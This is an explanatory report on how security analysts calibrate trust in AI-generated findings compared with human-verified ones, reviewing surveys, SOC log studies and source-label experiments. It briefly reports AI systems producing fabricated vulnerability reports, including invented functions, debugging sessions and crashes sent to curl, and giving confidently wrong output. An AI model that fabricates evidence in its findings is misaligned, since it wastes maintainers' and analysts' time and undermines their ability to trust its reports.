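# Trust calibration between security analysts and AI-generated findings

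## What a security finding is, and what it means to trust one

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a source, and their use of it, match how often the source is right. In computer security, the sources are colleagues, outside testers, automated tools and, increasingly, AI systems that investigate a problem and write up the result. A finding is a claim one of these sources makes about the security of a system, such as "this alert is a real intrusion" or "this code is exploitable", with whatever evidence supports it. Analysts act on false findings when they trust a source too much, and discard true ones or spend hours confirming them when they trust it too little.

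A finding can also be that nothing is wrong, for example that an alert is benign or an email is harmless. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, *assessment findings* include both possible results of examining a security control, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". A finding that nothing is wrong is a clearing verdict. It needs its own name because people seldom look again at something once a source has cleared it.

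### Who handles findings

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and decides which alerts are real. MITRE, an American non-profit research company, describes it in *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Alerts arrive when a rule or a statistical model matches something in the logs. Analysts first triage them, deciding which to close and which to pursue, but there are far too many to review them all. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. The paper puts the share of false alarms at up to 99% in one passage and up to 80% in another, so both figures warrant caution.

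A penetration tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to a health check at the doctor's. UK Government Security's skill definition, *Penetration testing*, includes testing for publicly known vulnerabilities, judging whether an attacker could exploit them, exploiting them where appropriate, and reporting the problems with ways to mitigate them. So a tester treats a scanning tool's finding as a lead to try out, and the client pays for the tester's own findings.

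Software maintainers look after a program's code, and much of what they receive comes from strangers. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an Infosecurity Magazine article from inside the OpenSSL encryption project, describes a rise from about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 to as many as 70 a month now. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A report that doesn't lead to a CVE may describe something the project already understands, be technically correct but hardly matter in practice, or be wrong, and it takes an experienced engineer to tell which. According to the article, showing that a flaw cannot be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

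AI now produces findings in both the SOC and software security. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a column by a vendor, describes the usual starting arrangement in the SOC, in which the AI system investigates an alert, assembles the evidence and recommends an action for an analyst to review and approve. A product that Elastic released as a technical preview in November follows the same pattern, according to Daws (2026) in *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams*. In a vendor's poll of 534 security and IT leaders, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use*, 74% had deployed AI agents in their SOC. In software security, AI systems read source code and flag possible flaws in bulk. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*,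 describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft began with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

The gap between those two numbers is why this report distinguishes AI-generated findings from human-verified ones. An AI-generated finding is one whose claim and write-up were produced by an AI system and that no person has confirmed yet. A human-verified finding is one that a person has confirmed, whether a person or a machine first produced it, so an AI-generated finding can become a human-verified one.

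### An invented example

Suppose an AI system in a company's security operations center (SOC) sends an analyst a report with three parts. The evidence is that a laptop in the accounts department contacted the domain billing-sync.example at 09:14, and that a reputation service, a database that rates domains by their past links to malware and fraud, lists that domain as malicious. The conclusion is that the laptop is compromised. The proposed response is for the analyst to isolate it from the network. The example is invented, but reports from real products have the same structure.

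The raw evidence here is a log line and a database entry. Either could be false even if the reasoning built on it were sound. Office networks reassign addresses, so the log line might belong to a different laptop that held the same address an hour earlier. The AI system might also have misreported the rating.

The report's conclusion that malicious software on the laptop opened the connection is an inference from those two facts. It can be false even if both facts are true. A mail filter on the laptop may have opened a link to inspect it, or the domain may have received its rating under a previous owner.

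The verdict is that this is a real intrusion. It can be right even when the inference is wrong. For example, the laptop might carry malware that contacts a different domain, while the mail filter made the 09:14 contact. Anyone who scores only verdicts will mark that report as correct.

The last part of a finding is the recommended action. If an attacker has already copied the employee's password, isolating the laptop won't remove the attacker's access, however accurate the verdict. But disconnecting a laptop for ten minutes while someone looks may be sensible even if the alarm turns out to be false.

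Reports sent to curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, show that findings can fail at different steps. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of talk slides by curl's lead developer, examines an early AI-written report whose evidence was fabricated. The function it blamed did not exist, the debugging session was made up, and the crash never happened. Fed up with such reports, the project ended its cash rewards for reported flaws on 1 February 2026. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) recounts that by April curl had stopped getting "AI slop" and was receiving good reports that people had made with AI help. Stenberg now complains that the reports are technically correct but often mistake an ordinary bug for a vulnerability. A maintainer who learned in 2025 to look for invented functions would not catch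 that error by doing so.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and industrial control that long predates language models. The standard review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It defines reliance as a behaviour. The review links the two through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

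Trust in a finding is a person's expectation that its source will be right, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is what the person does with the finding: accept it, check it, change it or discard it. Circumstances can make people rely on a source more or less than they trust it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. In a SOC, an analyst with two hundred alerts waiting may accept a finding while doubting it, and another may trust a finding fully but still open the log because the procedure requires it. A trust questionnaire would record the first analyst's doubt and the second's trust, which would mislead researchers about what each did.

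A source's reliability is how often its findings are correct on a stated kind of task, judged against a reference standard. The reference standard is the procedure whose result counts as the truth. For the laptop, that might be a forensic examination of the disk. Saying "The AI is right 90% of the time" means little without specifying which alerts it was tested on and which standard was used.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's capability. Lee and See plot trust against capability on a graph. On the diagonal the two are equal, above it is overtrust, and below it is distrust. They add two more properties, because a person's trust can match capability on average and the person can still judge badly. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability; it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity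 is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its performance at a particular moment.

An analyst's trust in an AI system can be right on average but wrong for every alert. Suppose the system is right on 90% of malicious-domain alerts and 60% of alerts about unusual employee logins, with equal numbers of each. An analyst who expects it to be right 75% of the time on both types is perfectly calibrated overall, but too suspicious of the domain alerts and too trusting of the login alerts. Trust also becomes miscalibrated over time if the reputation service goes out of date, or the vendor replaces the underlying model, and the analyst doesn't adjust.

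Lee and See divide the information behind these expectations into three kinds: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A log of past verdicts and whether they proved right is information about performance. Visible reasoning, the explanation or step-by-step account that an AI system shows with its finding, appears to be information about process, but whether it is depends on how faithfully it reflects what produced the verdict. Lee and See also draw on studies of trust between people to argue that trust tends to be fragile when it has a single basis and holds up better when it has several.

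### Accepting the wrong findings and rejecting the right ones

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for the two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

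False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose 10 of 10,000 events are attacks, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless events. It raises about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are false. Its recall, the share of real problems that it reports, is 100%, but its precision, the share of reported problems that are real, is about 9%. Analysts who learn to dismiss its alerts are right that most are false, but sooner or later they will dismiss an attack.

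For a single finding, the possibilities fit in a small table. The entries in it use the laptop.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI finding is right** | Correct acceptance: the infected laptop comes off the network | Under-reliance: the infected laptop stays connected |
| **AI finding is wrong** | Over-reliance: a healthy laptop goes offline and its user stops work | Correct rejection: the user carries on undisturbed |

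Under-reliance looks like the worse mistake here only because the finding was an alarm. If the AI system had cleared the same laptop instead, over-reliance would leave the attacker inside, while under-reliance would take up an hour of an analyst's time unnecessarily. The vendor's column in Help Net Security describes a real clearing verdict, in which an AI platform traced suspicious activity on a company's cloud account to the internet address of a shared employee workspace, and the team quickly confirmed the harmless explanation. If the explanation had been wrong and nobody had checked it, the alert would have closed in the same way.

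It takes a series of cases to show that an analyst trusts too much; one entry in the lower left cell is not enough. An analyst who accepts everything from a source that is right 98% of the time will occasionally accept a wrong finding, and may still be making the best use of their time. Researchers have several formulas for turning the counts into rates. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without looking for evidence against it, leads to entries in the over-reliance cell. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it came from a machine, even when it is as good as a person's, leads to entries in the under-reliance cell.

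The table also doesn't show whether the analyst checked the finding. The laptop report goes in the same cell whether an analyst accepts it at a glance or after forty minutes in the logs. The rate at which people accept a source's findings is separate from the rate at which they check them first, and this distinction matters a good deal for the most familiar claim in this area.

### The 2020 survey and its two readings

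The claim that security practitioners verify human results more than AI output traces back to a survey published on 11 March 2020 by WhiteHat Security, an application-security company then owned by NTT. The company questioned 102 people at the RSA Conference, a large industry gathering whose theme that year was "The Human Element". According to its press release, nearly 60% were more confident in "cyberthreat findings verified by humans over AI".

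This is weak evidence. Even for a random sample of 102, a result near 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, and people a vendor approaches at a conference are not a random sample. The release gives neither the wording of the question nor the split of the other 40% between preferring AI and seeing no difference. WhiteHat Security also had a commercial interest, since it advertised a platform "powered by artificial and human intelligence". Its chief technology officer used the survey in Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Will Always Need the Human Element* to argue that organisations need both AI and human-centred products. The respondents were also thinking of the AI of early 2020, before language models wrote investigation reports.

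More importantly, the survey compared findings by who had confirmed them, not by who had produced them. A listing for the full report on Bitpipe, a library of vendor papers, contrasts "human-verified" findings with "AI-verified ones", and a flaw that a scanner found and an engineer confirmed would count as human-verified. The trade press blurred this distinction within hours. *Nearly 60% of Security Professionals Trust Cybersecurity Findings Verified by Humans* (Security Magazine, 2020) kept the original phrase, but *Cybersecurity teams preferring human results shows mistrust in AI* (Forrester, 2020) changed it to "human results". From there, a reader could easily come to think that the respondents themselves verify work done by humans.

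The claim has two readings. The first is that practitioners trust a finding more when a person has confirmed it than when only an AI system has. In the laptop case, the analyst feels surer of the report when a colleague has signed off on it than when a second AI system has. The survey provides weak evidence about this reading.

On the second reading, practitioners re-check findings from people more often than findings from AI. Suppose the report comes once from a colleague and once from an AI system, with nobody's sign-off on either. The second reading concerns how often the analyst opens the log in each case, which the survey did not measure. If anything, greater trust in human work suggests less re-checking of it, so citing the 60% in support of the second reading gets the inference backwards. The second reading could still be true for other reasons, since re-checking is often a matter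 of routine. The vulnerability-handling guide from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes that each recipient of a case may need to validate the report independently. A team might well have such rules for colleagues' work and none yet for the output of its AI tools.

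## Whether analysts check AI findings more or less than human ones

Security practitioners say they distrust AI findings that nobody has reviewed, but the evidence on whether they check AI findings more often than their colleagues' findings is mostly indirect. It comes from surveys and from researchers' analysis of logs from two SOCs. In the surveys, practitioners give fairly consistent answers about how far they trust AI but conflicting answers about how much of its output they check. Some describe spending days validating AI output, while others say their organisations act on much of it unreviewed.

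### Trust in what AI decides alone

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes the fullest recent survey on trust. The 536 respondents all work for organisations that use AI or plan to. Of these, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. They complained of false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that was wrong. Over the same year, active use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78%, so many more people could see it fail. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, attributes the rise in complaints mainly to this wider use, and doesn't think AI has become worse.

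The survey also asked how often an AI security tool had led the respondent's team in the wrong direction in the past twelve months. About two-thirds said at least once, and 9% said more than 20 times. These counts don't give an error rate without the total number of investigations. Twenty bad leads would be a far worse record over fifty investigations than over fifty thousand. The counts also include only errors that somebody noticed, so a team that accepts everything its AI system produces could truthfully answer "never" if it hasn't yet had an incident as a result.

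Respondents then ticked the tasks on which they were confident in AI decisions made without human interaction:

| Task | Share confident in unreviewed AI decisions |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Judging behavioural anomalies | 29% |

No task had the confidence of a majority of respondents. The figures are shares of people, so the 49% doesn't mean that respondents expect AI to classify about half of threats correctly. Some may also have left a box empty because their team doesn't use AI for that task. Bromiley considers the 30% the most worrying figure, since everything later in a response depends on confirming that the threat is real. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley attributes the ranking to AI tools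 being good at structured problems and weak at new ones that depend on context. That explanation is plausible, but the survey measured only confidence.

Few of these teams could tell whether their confidence is deserved. 25% track recall, and 17% track the false-positive rate (how much harmless activity the system flags) as a formal metric. The most common measure of success, used by 45%, is the time and money saved on manual work. An AI system that closes alerts quickly but misses intrusions looks successful by that measure. However, 41% run AI analyses in parallel with their traditional systems, which at least gives them something to compare the AI's output with.

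Interviews help explain the low confidence. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners in 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They also worried about over-reliance. False alarms cause much of the trouble in SOC work today, but the practitioners expected missed attacks to become the greater concern as teams delegate more to the models.

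Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, reached a similar conclusion from 892 posts on three Reddit forums for security practitioners. They traced posters' reluctance to give AI more autonomy to hands-on experience with unreliable output, and found little sign of a general dislike of machines. One poster's team had replaced its older automation with a language-model tool, and now spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the tool as dealing with incidents. Nobody can verify who the posters are or what jobs they hold.

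Among the posts Nath and colleagues studied about AI already in use, 28% mentioned scripting and database queries, 26% mentioned reports, and only 18% mentioned triage and incident response. People seem to give AI the work that is easiest to check or undo. This affects every figure on checking, because analysts who would never let AI judge a suspected intrusion can't be recorded as checking its verdict on one.

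### Heavy checking and light checking

The most quoted evidence of heavy checking comes from *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026), a survey by Pentest-Tools.com, which sells security-testing software. All 158 respondents were practitioners who used AI-assisted tools to look for or validate vulnerabilities. Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 87.8% had come across results that needed significant manual validation. One respondent said an AI tool had produced 300 findings, and that it took two days of work to establish that 250 of them were junk.

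The 87.8% combines the 61.2% of respondents who answered "sometimes", which meant 5–25% of findings, with the 26.5% who answered "frequently", which meant more than a quarter. So almost three-quarters of respondents said that a quarter of findings or fewer need heavy validation. These answers are about how many findings need that validation, and fewer may get it. Only 20.3% said their team had a workflow for triaging more than 500 AI-generated candidates from a single engagement, and 29.7% said that such a volume would be unmanageable. A team that can't manage that volume has to accept some findings unread or ignore them, and the survey doesn't record which.

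For *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2026) surveyed 60 practitioners in 27 countries who find, assess, repair or disclose software flaws. Of the 51 who used AI for this work, 80% said it mainly gave them recommendations that still required human review. Another 14% said it supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6%, about three people, said it automated decisions with minimal oversight.

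Many participants described specific checks, such as comparing the output with published security standards, running a second tool, or reproducing the flaw in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). One relied largely on whether the output felt right. But the researchers asked what measures people took to verify the output, which presumes that they took some. They also recruited everyone through Freelancer.com, and freelancers, who depend on their reputations for work, have good reason to describe themselves as careful.

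The evidence of light checking comes from a survey by Fastly, a company that sells web-application security. In August and September 2025, it asked 1,015 people who influence their organisations' application-security decisions what percentage of the problems found by AI-driven tools are acted on without human review. Fastly says a third of respondents answered half or more, but the published figures add up to 30% (26% answered 51–75% and 4% answered 76–100%). Yet only 22% of respondents rated AI's accuracy as excellent.

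"Acted on" could mean many things, though, such as opening a ticket for a developer who will then read the code, or blocking a customer's traffic.

The same team could give both sets of answers. Suppose an AI scanner gives a team 100 findings a week. The team spends two days reproducing 20 of them, skims another 20, and sends the other 60 straight to developers as tickets. It would tell Pentest-Tools.com that findings "sometimes" need significant manual validation, and tell Fastly that it acts on 51–75% of them without human review.

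### Who paid, who answered and what they were asked

Fastly surveyed people with a say in buying security products, while Pentest-Tools.com surveyed people who use AI tools in testing. That difference could strongly affect the answers. Darktrace, which sells AI-based threat detection, reported in *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 18% of chief information security officers but only 9% of threat analysts said AI in their SOC could act independently. Among the analysts, 27% said AI only makes recommendations, compared with 5% of the chief information security officers.

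Bromiley found a similar split over AI risk management. Asked identically worded questions, 50% of senior leaders and 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for it. The gap may arise because the two groups work for different organisations. But if decision-makers tend to overstate how much AI does alone, Fastly's 30% is too high.

Bromiley works at Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, and Backslash Security, an application-security vendor, sponsored the SANS survey. Widespread complaints about AI don't obviously help a company that sells it, unless the company can present its own product as the exception. Other surveys' findings match commercial interests more closely. For example, Pentest-Tools.com, which sells testing and validation tools, concludes that validation is the bottleneck. This is no reason to think the numbers are false, but sponsors choose the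 questions and which answers go at the top of the press release.

A headline that rewords a survey question can distort the findings more than a sponsor does. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports on two surveys of around 450 security professionals by Cobalt, a penetration-testing company. The share of organisations relying *entirely* on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it is a drop in sole reliance, not necessarily in trust. An organisation that trusts its AI tools as much as before may have added human testers because a customer demanded them or because it could now afford them.

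Other results in the same article fit badly with a collapse. The share of respondents preferring a hybrid model, in which people support the AI's testing, rose by 22 percentage points to 47%, and the use of automation in low-risk environments also rose by 22 points. Respondents seem to have given up only on automation without people, and 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

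In Darktrace's survey, 89% of respondents said they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, yet 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until explainability improved. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% agreed with both. They may mean that they can see the reasoning but don't find it good enough to act on. Another possibility is that people readily agree with statements like these, since 92% said they need to understand how a defensive tool makes decisions before they can trust it, and 88% were confident they could explain AI outputs to business decision-makers and regulators.

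In Darktrace's survey, 70% of respondents said that AI in their SOC can act only with human approval. Approval doesn't always involve checking, because a person can approve an action without opening the evidence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, describes human oversight as widely proposed but hardly evaluated, and lists as an open question when reviewers catch AI errors and when they merely approve them.

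The table sets out what each survey's best-known figure measures.

| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromiley: 63% | SANS, with a vendor as sponsor | 536 IT and security professionals | Having seen significant shortcomings in AI |
| *AI pentesting in 2026*: 87.8% | A vendor of testing tools | 147 users of AI for generating findings | Having met findings that need heavy validation |
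| Kholoosi and colleagues: 80% | University researchers | 51 freelancers who use AI | Describing AI output as recommendations for human review |
| Fastly: "a third" | A vendor of web security | 1,015 people who influence security decisions | Estimating that half or more of AI-found issues are acted on unreviewed |
| Cobalt, in Muncaster: 29% to 9% | A penetration-testing company | Around 450 security professionals | Relying on AI automation alone |
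| Darktrace: 74% | A vendor of AI-based detection | Security staff, from chiefs to analysts | Saying they limit AI's autonomy for now |

None of these figures is a rate of checking, and none has a counterpart for findings from people.

### What the logs of two SOCs record

Logs avoid the weaknesses of self-reporting, but they record only what passes through the software. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks and helped fund the study. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22% were requests to write or edit text. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues infer that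 most analysts want evidence and context from AI so they can decide for themselves.

At least some of this has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't look up a domain's current reputation or a laptop's history, so there was often little point in asking it whether an alert was real. Analysts could also get close to a verdict without asking for one, because the model's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour. The logs don't record whether anyone checked the answers. AI products in SOCs have since begun running whole investigations, which gives analysts a complete finding to accept or reject.

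Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a system of this newer kind. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC and helped build an AI companion that searches the logs, checks reputation services and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The team compared its drafts with the reports that six other analysts filed on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. Counting reused text would therefore have greatly overstated how often they accepted the AI's judgement.

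It is harder to tell how much the analysts checked. They sent follow-up messages to the companion on only 17 tickets, but they may have checked more often than that. For most of the study, the companion's drafts included screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and reading a screenshot leaves no trace in the log. The analysts added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, so they had apparently opened at least one source themselves on nearly half of the tickets.

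Ticket closing times suggest that the analysts seldom repeated the whole investigation. One analyst closed 39 tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes each, including the companion's run time. The same analyst had estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand.

When analysts changed the companion's verdict, they nearly always made it less severe, and they made only two verdicts more severe. The companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Local knowledge explains many of these changes, since 15 of the 26 involved one pattern of web traffic that looks odd in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. Analysts contradicted the companion outright on seven tickets, each time changing "malicious" to "benign".

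The published counts also imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's verdicts that an alert was harmless. The analysts may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so a missed intrusion would look the same in these records as a correct decision.

The six analysts volunteered and chose which tickets to give the companion, and three of them handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers offered the companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers judged more experienced, because those analysts were less likely to miss its errors. A less experienced team might have checked less or known less about what to look for. Banstola and colleagues have no comparable record of what these analysts do with a colleague's draft.

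### The nearest comparison with colleagues' work

The closest evidence to a direct comparison between AI and colleagues comes from software developers. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 of them for its 2026 *State of Code* report. While 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it to the project's history. And 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing code written by colleagues. Sonar has an obvious interest in the subject, and its summary of the report says that users of its own product are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by AI-generated code.

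The 38% is the only figure in these surveys that compares AI's work with colleagues' work, and it measures how much effort review takes. Developers who find AI-generated code harder to review could review it less often, or they could review it more often because it contains more mistakes. The 48% is closer to a checking rate, but it covers only AI-assisted code and excludes developers who check most but not all of their commits.

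Press coverage made the comparison look stronger than it was. ITPro reported in the headline of *So much for ‘trust but verify’* that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, and that 38% say this is because it takes longer to review than colleagues' code. Sonar had found that 48% *always* check, so the other 52% includes people who usually do. The 38% were comparing the effort of reviewing AI-generated code with that of reviewing colleagues' code, not explaining why they skipped checks.

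The same article mentions an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 67% of developers said they actively review code before deployment. Differences between the questions could explain the gap between this figure and the other survey's 48%, even if developers' habits didn't change. It is easier to say yes to "actively" than to "always", and developers have more time to review code before deployment than before committing it.

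Developers' work also differs from security analysts' work. Developers can run AI-generated code to see whether it passes its tests, and in many teams someone else reviews it before release. An analyst who accepts a verdict that an alert is harmless has no equivalent test to run, and often nobody looks at the alert again. Developers also submit AI-assisted code as their own, so they have to check it before anyone else sees it, whereas a colleague has had a chance to check their own code before a developer receives it.

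No study found so far has measured both checking rates in the same security team, so the claim that practitioners check human results more than AI output is unproven. If anything, surveys suggest that they check AI findings more, since practitioners express little confidence in unreviewed AI decisions and many describe laborious validation. WhiteHat's 2020 survey found a preference for human-verified findings, which fits that guess but is evidence about trust rather than checking.

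Inferring analysts' trust from how often they check findings is only a guess, because routine and workload also affect checking. At eSentire, for example, second-level analysts' duties include reviewing junior analysts' work, however much they trust a particular junior. A team overwhelmed by AI findings could also check its colleagues' findings more often simply because there are fewer of them.

To settle this question, researchers would need to follow one team that receives similar findings from both sources and record what evidence its analysts open before accepting each one. They would have to match the findings for difficulty, since teams tend to give AI the easier work, and separate the checks analysts choose to make from those the team's procedures require.

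## Why the source of a finding changes how it is judged

Analysts may doubt an AI-generated finding because AI systems have misled them before, or simply because a machine wrote it. A survey can't separate these reasons, since someone who reports low trust in AI may have both. Researchers can separate them with an experiment that changes only the finding's stated author. In the laptop case, half the analysts would read the report under a colleague's name and half under an AI system's name. The log line, domain rating and conclusion would be identical, so any difference in how often the two groups accepted the report would come from the name.

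It can be rational to judge the same finding differently depending on its source. The source's name is one of the few clues an analyst has when they can't judge the finding itself, and an analyst whose AI tools have often been wrong may reasonably apply that experience to a new tool. Whether the analyst is making a mistake also depends on how often each source is right.

### The same reports with a human or an AI adviser

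van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, ran the label experiment closest to security work. Their 57 participants were master's students in computer science at two universities, who had three hours of training the day before. Each student assessed eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which rates how likely attackers are to exploit a software flaw. Every report ended with a recommendation to rate that likelihood as medium or high. The researchers attributed half of the recommendations to "A. Milliband", a senior human analyst with over 15 years of experience, and half to "HackHunter", an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. They also reversed half of the recommendations, so that these contradicted the centre's own rating.

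The students disagreed more often with the AI than with the human. In a logistic regression, the odds of disagreement were about 1.9 times as high when a recommendation came from the AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8; coefficient 0.65, p = 0.001). At that ratio, a student who would reject 30% of the human's recommendations would reject about 45% of the AI's.

Reversing a recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the students could barely tell the centre's real advice from its opposite. Students with some security experience disagreed less often overall but were no better at picking out the reversed recommendations.

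The published design allows another explanation of the main result. In the table that assigns recommendations to students, the human's recommendations are all "medium" and those of the AI, HackHunter, are all "high", at least for the first of the two student groups. If the students were generally reluctant to rate a flaw as high, they would have disagreed more with HackHunter's recommendations no matter who they were said to come from. Repeating the experiment with each source giving both kinds of recommendation would settle this.

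The students also rated each recommendation's apparent bias on a five-point scale, and the source made no difference to these ratings. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because a small or noisy experiment may miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin within which they would call two groups equivalent, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If the data rule out both, the difference is probably smaller than the margin, though it need not be zero.

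van Gerwen and colleagues borrowed their margin from drug regulation, where two products count as equivalent if one measures between 80% and 125% of the other. The ratings passed easily. On a five-point scale this is a generous margin, since a rating of 2.5 would count as equivalent to anything from 2.0 to about 3.1. The regression is more informative. It puts the effect of the AI label on perceived bias at almost exactly zero, with a confidence interval of about 0.14 points either way. By comparison, students who disagreed with a recommendation rated it 0.58 points more biased, whoever had made it. So they rejected the AI's advice more often without regarding it as more slanted. They may have thought it less competent, which the bias questions didn't cover.

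The researchers call their study a "plausibility probe" and want it repeated with professionals. The students may resemble junior SOC analysts in experience, but they had no prior experience with HackHunter, no queue of other work and nobody to answer to if they were wrong. The labels also compared an algorithm with a veteran analyst, and findings attributed to a trainee might have been judged less favorably than HackHunter's.

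### Cadets, news readers and code reviewers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, surveyed in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested, and, at random, whether the recommendation was right.

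Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They responded much more to how well the source had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested source and 4.6% for one still in testing. The public switched more often than the cadets, but neither the source nor its testing made a significant difference to them. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

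Kahn and colleagues also counted errors in the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias, is probably inflated. The number of trials roughly matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, and anyone who didn't switch counted as rejecting the advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The main text also gives no matching rates for advice from the human analyst, so readers can't tell whether these errors had anything to do with the advice coming from an AI.

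In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels change how people judge an argument. In the study, 505 adults in the United States each read 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label, and rated the comments' logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the commenter.

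| Label on the comments | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants judged fallacies labelled "AI" about as harshly as fallacies with no label, but they rated the same fallacies almost a point sounder under the human label. Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings under every label, so the human label raised ratings only for comments with fallacies. People who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests they read less closely.

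If analysts behave the same way, the concern is that they will be too lenient with colleagues' findings. A reader would be more likely to miss the faulty inference in the laptop report, that malware must have opened the connection, if the report carried a colleague's name. But incident reports are very different from news comments, and an analyst can test a claim against the logs. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a similar preference in judgements of literary style. When the researchers swapped the labels on human and AI texts, the share of people choosing the AI's text rose from 47.8% to 61.5%.

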